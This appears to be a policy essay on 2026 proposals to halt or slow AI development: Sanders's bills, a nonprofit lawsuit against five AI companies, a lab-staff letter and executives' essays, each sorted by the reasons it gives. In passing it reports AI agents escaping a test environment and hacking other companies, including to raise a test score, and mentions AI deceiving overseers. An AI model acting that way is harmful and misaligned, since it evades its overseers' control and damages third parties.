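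Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* warns that a ban in the West would move research to China, rogue states and criminal groups. This objection applies only to a Western ban, and the statement doesn't limit the prohibition to any country. Tristan Harris, a signatory, argued that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it can't control. He cited President Xi's request for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems as evidence that the two countries can cooperate. This is a weak precedent because neither government had much to gain from handing its nuclear weapons to an AI, whereas both may expect to gain a great deal from superintelligence. Harris's argument works only if both governments believe they couldn't control superintelligence.

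## Demands for a halt in Congress and in court, 2026

Five months after the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont quoted it and the 2023 pause letter in a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Sanders is best known for campaigning against inequality, and most of his reasons differ from those of the people he quoted.

### What the moratorium would stop

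Sanders first called for a national data center moratorium on 16 December 2025, citing jobs and children's development. According to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025), he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. He introduced his bill on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version on 24 June, with eight co-sponsors including Jim McGovern and Rashida Tlaib (U.S. House, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

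The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading data centres that train or run AI models at scale. The ban would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling, including some centres that have nothing to do with AI.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and make AI companies share their wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and that the communities around them had approved them. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

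The bill does not limit training itself. Companies could keep using their existing data centres and could move chips from serving customers to training new models. A data centre at the 20-megawatt threshold could power very roughly 14,000 H100 chips, which at full capacity would complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about twelve weeks. Training methods would also keep improving, and at the rate MIRI's researchers cite, the same chips could do the work of three times as many a year later. The moratorium would therefore slow frontier training without stopping it, and Sanders's office overstates its effect by calling it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

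Companies could not easily avoid the bill by building abroad, because it would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country is likely to have a law that guarantees union jobs and gives local people a veto, so the ban would apply almost everywhere. The ban would not stop China from building data centres with its own chips.

### Sanders's reasons

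Sanders made his case on the Senate floor on 25 February, in a speech titled *Artificial Intelligence* in the Congressional Record (Sanders, 2026).

| Reason | Kind | What a halt to construction would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade | Present harms (6) | Limit the chips available to do people's work |
| Data centres use huge amounts of electricity and water | Present harms (6) | Stop the problem from growing |
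| A few billionaires are gaining wealth and power, and deciding for everyone | Present harms (6); lack of public consent (7) | Little, and it could make existing centres more valuable to their owners |
| Children are forming friendships with AI and becoming isolated | Children (2) | Almost nothing, since existing chatbots would stay |
| Superintelligent AI could escape human control and threaten the human race | Loss of control (5); unspecified extinction (4) | Slow it down |

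Job losses justify this demand better than they justified the 2023 letter's. A company needs chips to run AI workers as well as to train them, so a shortage of data centres would limit how many people it could replace. Six of the ten warnings in the bill's first list of findings are about automation, including the Ford chief executive's prediction that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs. Only one, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", is about people dying (living people, kind 1).

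Electricity bills are a good reason to regulate data centres, but a poor reason to halt their construction until there is a law on AI safety. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would make data centres supply their own power, which could protect households without stopping construction.

In the speech, Sanders said that 72% of American teenagers have used AI for companionship, and asked whether anyone wants to give technology companies more power over children's development. Ocasio-Cortez raised sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children when they announced the bill. Unlike Yudkowsky, neither warned that children might die, and the bill doesn't mention children.

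Sanders looks no more than ten years ahead in the speech. The bill comes closest to a distant-future reason when it requires that AI products not threaten "the future of humanity", which it lists alongside the well-being of working families and civil rights. This fits kind 3 only on a generous reading, because the phrase has no timescale and Sanders, when he used it again in September, was complaining that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" would decide that future instead of the public.

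### What other lawmakers tell voters

Other supporters of the moratorium have focused more on household concerns. At a press conference on 17 November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained that data centres were raising costs, straining the grid and "dirtying our air and water", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a moratorium the same month, after his party lost heavily in the midterm elections (Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

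Politicians have an obvious motive to talk about power bills, since nearly every voter pays one. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) cites an ABC News poll in which 66% of Americans opposed building more data centres in the country. The result doesn't show how many want to halt AI, because someone can dislike the noise and the bills and still use a chatbot every day.

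Politicians who answer to living voters still mention later generations. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill in November to keep data centres off public land, and said it would protect that land "for the generations who come after us". She was talking about places to hunt, fish and graze livestock. Such appeals are common in politics, so it is mildly informative that Sanders didn't make one about AI.

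### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders went much further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would fill the main gap in the moratorium by restricting development directly.

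The reasons are also closer to those of AI safety campaigners. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from his Senate office, Sanders argues that companies are already losing control of their systems, and Casar warns of a risk to "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans" (kinds 1 and 5). The release also warns that AI-designed bioweapons might kill tens of millions of people. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from Common Dreams, reports that when reporters asked about alarmism, Sanders said he preferred it to being "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel". He was speaking as a parent, but he didn't name any danger to children.

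Dean Ball's objection to the superintelligence statement, that any legal definition would outlaw useful systems, applies to this bill too. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Sanders had told the Senate in February that AI already lies, cheats and blackmails. If he is right, the ban might cover models already on sale, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

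President Trump responded that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", because whoever wins the race to it wins. Casar acknowledged another objection, which some in the technology industry share, that the United States shouldn't be forced to pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the government would seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching one.

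None of these bills is close to becoming law. At the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed that both versions of the moratorium bill were still in committee. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but they are divided over a moratorium, and Trump could veto one. Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said after the midterms that he was confident data centre construction would continue, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

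### What the lawsuit asks a court to do

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco, seeking action that Congress had not taken. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Seven weeks earlier, the Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban because it wanted "a more measured approach".

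The plaintiffs want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* adds that the order would also prohibit work on AI that improves itself without human oversight. Existing products would stay on sale.

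This resembles the 2023 letter's limit, but with each company's best model in place of GPT-4. It has a similar weakness, because a model can be better at coding and worse at something else. It would also keep the companies in their present order, because a company that is behind could not catch up. Developers outside the five would be free to continue.

### How the unfair competition claim works

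The plaintiffs rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The section lets a plaintiff argue that a company broke another law in the course of business and that a court should therefore stop the practice. These plaintiffs cite California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, its rules against public nuisances and its protection of computers from unauthorised access.

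The claim about computer access is the best supported by facts. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. But a break-in by one company's agents is a stronger argument for tighter security at that company than for freezing development at all five companies.

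A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms a community's health or interferes with its use of property. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, argues that the companies are creating one by knowingly building systems that pose a catastrophic risk. This claim is broad enough to justify a freeze, but it depends mostly on harm that has not happened yet, and courts are usually reluctant to stop an activity because of harm it might cause.

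Private plaintiffs under section 17200 must also have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a case the state's medical association brought against the insurer Aetna. Diverted staff time could therefore give the plaintiffs standing to sue, although the loss they most want to prevent is "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet" (kind 1), according to the complaint as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

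An appeal to future generations would not have helped the plaintiffs meet this requirement, because people not yet born can't have lost money to OpenAI. None of the passages that reporters quoted from the complaint mentions future generations, but in a lawsuit that omission is poor evidence of what the plaintiffs believe.

### Company leaders' warnings as evidence

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on AI's potential to destroy civilization. It also cites a Securities and Exchange Commission filing, made two days before the lawsuit, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

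These statements are useful in court because a company can't easily claim ignorance of a danger that its own chief executive has described on television. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, but that includes outcomes other than extinction. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in a securities filing, so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. If the tactic works, executives may become less willing to discuss their fears publicly.

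### Children in the plaintiffs' press release

The plaintiffs had more freedom in their press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reproduces. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund mentions jobs, electricity bills and how children learn, and wants Americans to have "a say and a stake" in AI's future (kind 7). Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative says that chatbots have pushed children towards suicide and that AI tools have turned children's photos into sexual abuse images.

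A freeze on new models would leave those chatbots and tools in use. Istook responds that the protections her group has won for children will not be enough if companies build AI they can't control. She says the group joined the lawsuit to protect children's "entire future", before there is "nothing left to protect". She means children who are already alive, so this reason counts under kind 2, not kind 3.

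### Replies and related cases

Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the other four companies did not immediately respond, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The court had not ordered anything when the first reports appeared.

OpenAI's answers to earlier lawsuits suggest what the defence might be. In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The nonprofits can answer that they are asking a judge to apply existing law, but a judge may still hesitate to halt much of an industry while Congress is considering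 doing so.

The Hawaii plaintiff also wrote about the world that "our children and grandchildren" will inherit. Some of those grandchildren may not have been born yet, but the phrase covers only two generations, so it falls far short of an appeal to astronomical future value.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of harming children by giving information to school shooters and offering guidance on self-harm. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order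 against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. The states can point to particular children who they say have already been hurt, which is much easier to argue in court than a risk of extinction.

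## AI company staff and executives who want the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, three and a half months before the nonprofits sued, employees of four of the five defendants made a much milder request. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

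### Why the signatories want the tools

The letter, reproduced in full in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, has fewer than 200 words. The signatories write that leading companies think they may soon automate AI research. They say nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Society might then need to buy time. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that there is not yet a way to coordinate a slowdown.

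The warning came a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The statement gives one clear reason, loss of control (kind 5 in the classification). It also refers to "emerging risks" without naming any. It doesn't mention extinction, deaths, children or later generations.

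A signatory can want tools for slowing AI development while doubting that anyone will need them. But a government might abuse the power those tools provide, and several signatories raised this worry. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, warned that badly designed limits could do more harm than good. Both signed because they thought that a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse. That is a good reason if governments would create some mechanism in a crisis anyway, but it is weaker if they would otherwise do nothing.

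One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the request would achieve anything. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they pressure managers, but that this one was addressed to a government that dislikes ceding decisions to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters very useful because they help officials justify acting.

### Who signed

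The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison eventually recorded 1,324.

Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the statement by the first evening. Many of those who did not sign may never have seen it. Support was much stronger among senior leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

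Dean Ball also signed. He had opposed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence and had since joined OpenAI. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

### What the 70 comments say

Seventy signatories left a public comment. The table counts each comment under every kind of reason it contains, so the numbers add up to more than 70.

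| Kind of reason | Comments |
|---|---|
| Living people in general (1) | 4 |
| Children (2) | 1 |
| Later generations or long-run potential (3) | 1 |
| Extinction with no further reason (4) | 1 |
| Loss of control, freedom or dignity (5) | 15 |
| Present harms (6) | 7 |
| Lack of public consent (7) | 3 |
| Moral status of AI (8) | 0 |
| None of the eight | 44 |

Most of the 44 signatories in the last row wrote that AI is moving too fast for society or safety research to keep up, or that no company can slow down alone. They gave reasons for wanting a slowdown but did not say who would be harmed without one. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic, for example, wrote that he was "quite scared of the pace of progress" but did not explain what he feared would happen.

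An anonymous Google employee wanted a world where "my kids can have a full life" rather than one where "they are wiped out", which is as plain as Yudkowsky's language in TIME. The same person hoped for tools that suit "AI's needs", which might hint at the moral status of AI but could equally refer to technical needs.

Klaudia Krawiecka, a security engineer at Meta, was the only signatory to mention later generations. She wrote that "we owe future generations" a technology deployed with intention and not just speed. She didn't suggest that those generations might never exist, so only a generous reading would count this as a reason about the distant future. None of the 70 signatories cited the number of people who might live in the future.

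Some of the other labels are debatable. Three of the four comments in the first row are about survival, and a stricter reader would move them to kind 4. Patryk Grzelak, for example, writes that technology "shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival". In the fourth, Teddy Lee observes only that seat belts and speed limits save lives. About half a dozen comments in the last row mention oversight, misalignment or a future shaped by markets, and could arguably be counted with the 15 about loss of control. None of these changes would add a distant-future reason.

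Only 6% of the signatories left a comment, so the comments are a poor sample. Most commenters used their own names, and employers and journalists could read what they wrote, which may have discouraged them from mentioning death. Only five comments are anonymous, too few to show whether people wrote more frankly when nobody could identify them.

The commenters also disagreed about how serious the danger was. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. All three could sign the same statement because it left open whether anyone should slow down.

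### Whether the wording hides the danger

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, welcomed the statement as progress but thought it far from candid. In a clause-by-clause reading that Mowshowitz reproduces, he first objects to the opening, where the signatories write that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares says that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it at once.

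He also thinks the public will take "emerging risks" to mean break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while signatories may have in mind machines that copy themselves, build their own factories and crush humanity. He finds the references to security measures and oversight also misleading, because they suggest that ordinary precautions could contain a superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

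Mowshowitz agrees with much of this and would have liked stronger language. But he defends the vagueness as deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. He thinks many of them would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop". He also praises "pace" as a new word without the associations of "pause" and "shutdown".

The list of signatories supports Mowshowitz. Ball would hardly have signed a text that implied a ban, and Hadfield and Kratzer might have refused one that described the danger as Soares does. The signatories' comments only partly support Soares's suspicion. A few were evidently thinking of the end of humanity, including Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, who called building such systems without adequate controls "insane and suicidal". Others wrote about hospitals, jobs or discrimination. So the ambiguity probably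 hides real disagreement among the signatories as well as a shared fear.

If Mowshowitz is right, though, the fact that the statement omits extinction and future generations is no evidence that its drafters weren't worried about them. Drafters who want as many signatures as possible will leave out any reason that might put people off, even one they hold themselves.

### Disease as a reason not to stop for good

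Some signatories who want the option to slow down also think that people would die if development stopped permanently. Vie McCoy of OpenAI told followers who want faster progress that they were all on the side of "eliminating death and disease", and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". McCoy also looked forward to people living alongside many superintelligences in a "Multipolar galaxy", and offered this distant future as a reason to build superintelligence eventually.

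In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He uses his father's death to explain why he doesn't want the shutdown of AI development that Yudkowsky had argued for by describing a child's lost tooth.

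In the same essay, Amodei argues for a slowdown and gives two main reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that worse could follow if AI grows more powerful without adequate safeguards. He thinks slowing down for "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk.

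By his own reasoning, that delay would do harm. Bostrom's figure implies 62 million deaths a year, so a two-year delay would lead to up to 124 million deaths, on the extreme assumption that AI would have prevented all of them. The delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1.5 percentage points. So Amodei can justify it by counting only people alive today, provided he thinks the danger is that serious. The damage to the internet would not be enough to justify the delay, so the argument depends on what he expects to follow that damage, which he describes much less precisely.

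Amodei also says that the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them, he argues, would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI, and he compares it to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair objection to a pause meant for research, but the 2023 letter proposed using the time mainly to write safety rules and set up outside audits, and Amodei now wants much the same things.

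### Amodei's second essay and a six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

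A delay of that length also means losing more progress than it used to. The same report cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work in late 2026 would produce about as much progress as twelve weeks in late 2025.

Amodei also outlined a law for frontier companies under which a regulator could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. The delay would give people time to check each such model before it helped build a better one.

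He remains opposed to a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons:

- Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
- The benefits of AI are great.
- He believes that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

The first reason depends on some countries carrying on, so it would not apply if every developer stopped, as the San Francisco marchers proposed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. The second reason supports building AI eventually, but not necessarily soon. That leaves the third reason, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't.

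Amodei's partial answer is that the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and monitor AI. That is true, and it is a good reason not to treat 10% or 25% as a fixed probability. But it doesn't show that the risk can be made small, just as a surgeon's care can reduce the risk of an operation without making it safe.

### Altman and Brockman on staying in control

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

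Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits based on perplexity. He warned that AI might help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He wanted developers to stop at the first limit until they were much better at understanding and monitoring AI, but didn't define the required milestone. Perplexity is also a rough guide to danger, since two models could predict text equally well while only one had learned to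 deceive people.

| Text | Reasons to slow down or set limits | Reasons to keep building |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Loss of control (5); cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption (6); society needs a say (7) | Cures, prosperity, democracy; authoritarian rivals |
| Amodei, November | Loss of control (5); cyberattacks and biological weapons (6) | Cures, science, less poverty; authoritarian rivals |
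| Altman and Brockman | Loss of control, agency and freedom (5); society must decide how far AI should exceed people (7) | Scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments, national security |

The last column contains the most direct appeals in these arguments to the lives of people alive today. Amodei and Altman want to keep building AI partly because people are ill and dying, and want to slow down mainly because people might lose control of it. Altman and Brockman don't mention extinction, children or later generations. Neither does Amodei in the part of his case for slowing down that comes before he discusses legislation.

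Altman and Brockman's main reason would apply even if AI were not going to kill anyone. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Such an AI would presumably leave people in charge if they wanted that, but they could still lose control in practice. If a government had an adviser whose advice always worked but whose reasoning no minister could follow, the ministers could still overrule the adviser, but they would have no good grounds for doing so. Before long, the adviser would in effect be governing.

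In a post that day, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he loves technological acceleration but loves "people more". He mentioned no deaths or injuries, so this barely counts as an argument about harm to living people.

### Company interests

Critics have long suspected that AI companies have commercial reasons for their warnings. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", called his endorsement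 conflicted, partly because he also feared regulatory capture.

Amodei's proposal only partly fits this charge. His law would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter rules and leave AI companies fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for a ban on stricter state rules and limits on its liability. Still, a start-up would have to follow the rules as soon as it reached the frontier, which is also when it would begin to threaten Anthropic's business.

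The delay's timing also drew suspicion, because Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October securities filing. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example of caution. Nobody outside the company could check the original schedule, and the products that earn money came out as usual. The filing suggests that the delay is real, since a false statement in it could lead to legal trouble, and Tech Trenches accepts this. Tech Trenches had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, arguing that one of them never would.

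The delay evidently didn't frighten investors, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. It is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day anyway.

OpenAI also has an interest in common limits. Altman and Brockman write that pausing their most capable models in September came at "a real competitive cost", and under a rule that bound every company, OpenAI's competitors would have to hold back too. That reason is selfish, but "Pacing the Frontier" describes the same competitive problem, and a company that sincerely wanted to be careful would ask for the same rule.

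Commercial interests can also discourage warnings and calls for a slowdown. The nonprofits' lawsuit used executives' warnings against their own companies. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees became millionaires through the listing, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, and a long slowdown could cost them a lot of money. Those who signed in July were asking for a power that governments might one day use in ways that reduce the signatories' own wealth.

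Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it matters when readers have to take somebody's word. They don't have to take Amodei's word that AI agents can escape, because OpenAI disclosed that some had. But he gives little argument for his belief that Anthropic can build far more powerful systems safely, and the value of his company depends on it.

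## Arguments for delay that do rest on the distant future

Amodei wants AI to advance partly because it might cure diseases that people are dying of now, and Bostrom makes a similar point against MIRI's treaty. Someone who also gives weight to everyone who might live in the distant future can answer that a few decades of delay hardly matter if they make humanity more likely to survive. Philosophers and effective altruists have explicitly given such reasons (kind 3), mostly in papers and forum posts written for one another.

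### Potential lives lost by waiting

In *Astronomical Waste*, a short philosophical paper about technology in general, Bostrom (2003) worked out what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He doesn't call for a halt to AI, and he mentions a technological "singularity" only as one way people now alive might live long enough to benefit.

His estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He supposes that an advanced civilization could use each star to power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Each star could then support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> lives lost, or about 10<sup>29</sup>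 a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he gives a second estimate that counts only biological humans. With ten billion around each star, the loss is still over ten trillion lives a second. In both estimates, the lives lost are those of people who never come to exist.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point cut in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years. The size of the future population doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies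 both losses equally.

The result depends heavily on discounting, which means giving less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by 1%, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. Even without discounting, the argument supports a halt to AI only if the halt makes survival more likely, and the paper doesn't discuss whether it would.

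Later writers have made the argument less clear. Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the value lost through delay, which is a reason to hurry. But according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, people often use the term for the value that would be lost through extinction, which is a reason for caution.

Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway. For them, he wrote, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, because it would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He argued that they should want safety, but also want technology to arrive soon enough to save living people from old age. He returned to this conflict between safety and speed in 2026.

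### The 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

Six months after the 2023 pause letter, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause. West (2023), in *Debate series*, introduced it by noting that the letter had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. The posts collected in *AI Pause Debate (2023)* range from Greg Colbourn's call for a global stop to Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". Aaron Scher, who later helped write MIRI's plan for a worldwide halt, contributed "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better".

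Matthew Barnett brought future generations into the debate to argue against an indefinite pause. (He is a critic of MIRI's book, not the Peter Barnett who helped draft MIRI's treaty.) In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He feared that a temporary pause could turn into a lasting one, as happened when Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident and ended up phasing out nuclear power. He also doubted that companies could prove a system safe even in decades, because an AI might hide its intentions from people who examine it closely. That is a problem for PauseAI, which asks for such proof.

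Barnett expected a ban to become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. He estimated that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cost about $1 million in 2023 and might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. MIRI's draft treaty later set its ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. He thought that stopping everyone who could afford that much computing or might publish a better training method would probably take a world government with intrusive surveillance. If that government lasted for centuries, people might come to see technological stasis as natural, until some other disaster killed them all. Barnett didn't find this especially plausible, but he called it "somewhat paradoxical" for longtermists to risk such stasis, since they fear existential catastrophes mainly because these would permanently cut off humanity's future.

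Barnett also questioned the premises of "Astronomical Waste", which he described as effective altruists' standard reply to worries about the downsides of delay. He thought it assumed that existing people are replaceable, and that a space-faring civilization would be just as valuable if it started a million years late. He asked why we should worry so much about giving AI the right values if human values could survive a million years of cultural and biological change.

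This is a good objection to a delay of a million years, but values would probably change much less in thirty years, so it is a weak objection to a delay that short. The argument also doesn't assume that people are replaceable, since a longtermist can regard every death during a pause as a terrible loss and still think extinction would be far worse.

Two supporters of a pause answered Barnett without relying on future generations. One thought governments would abandon the pause before accepting a police state. The other wanted permanent restrictions only on systems that nobody had rigorously shown to be safe. A more sceptical reader asked whether support for a pause depended on how much one values people who might exist in a thousand years. It doesn't have to, because people who expect AI to kill them soon have enough reason to want a pause.

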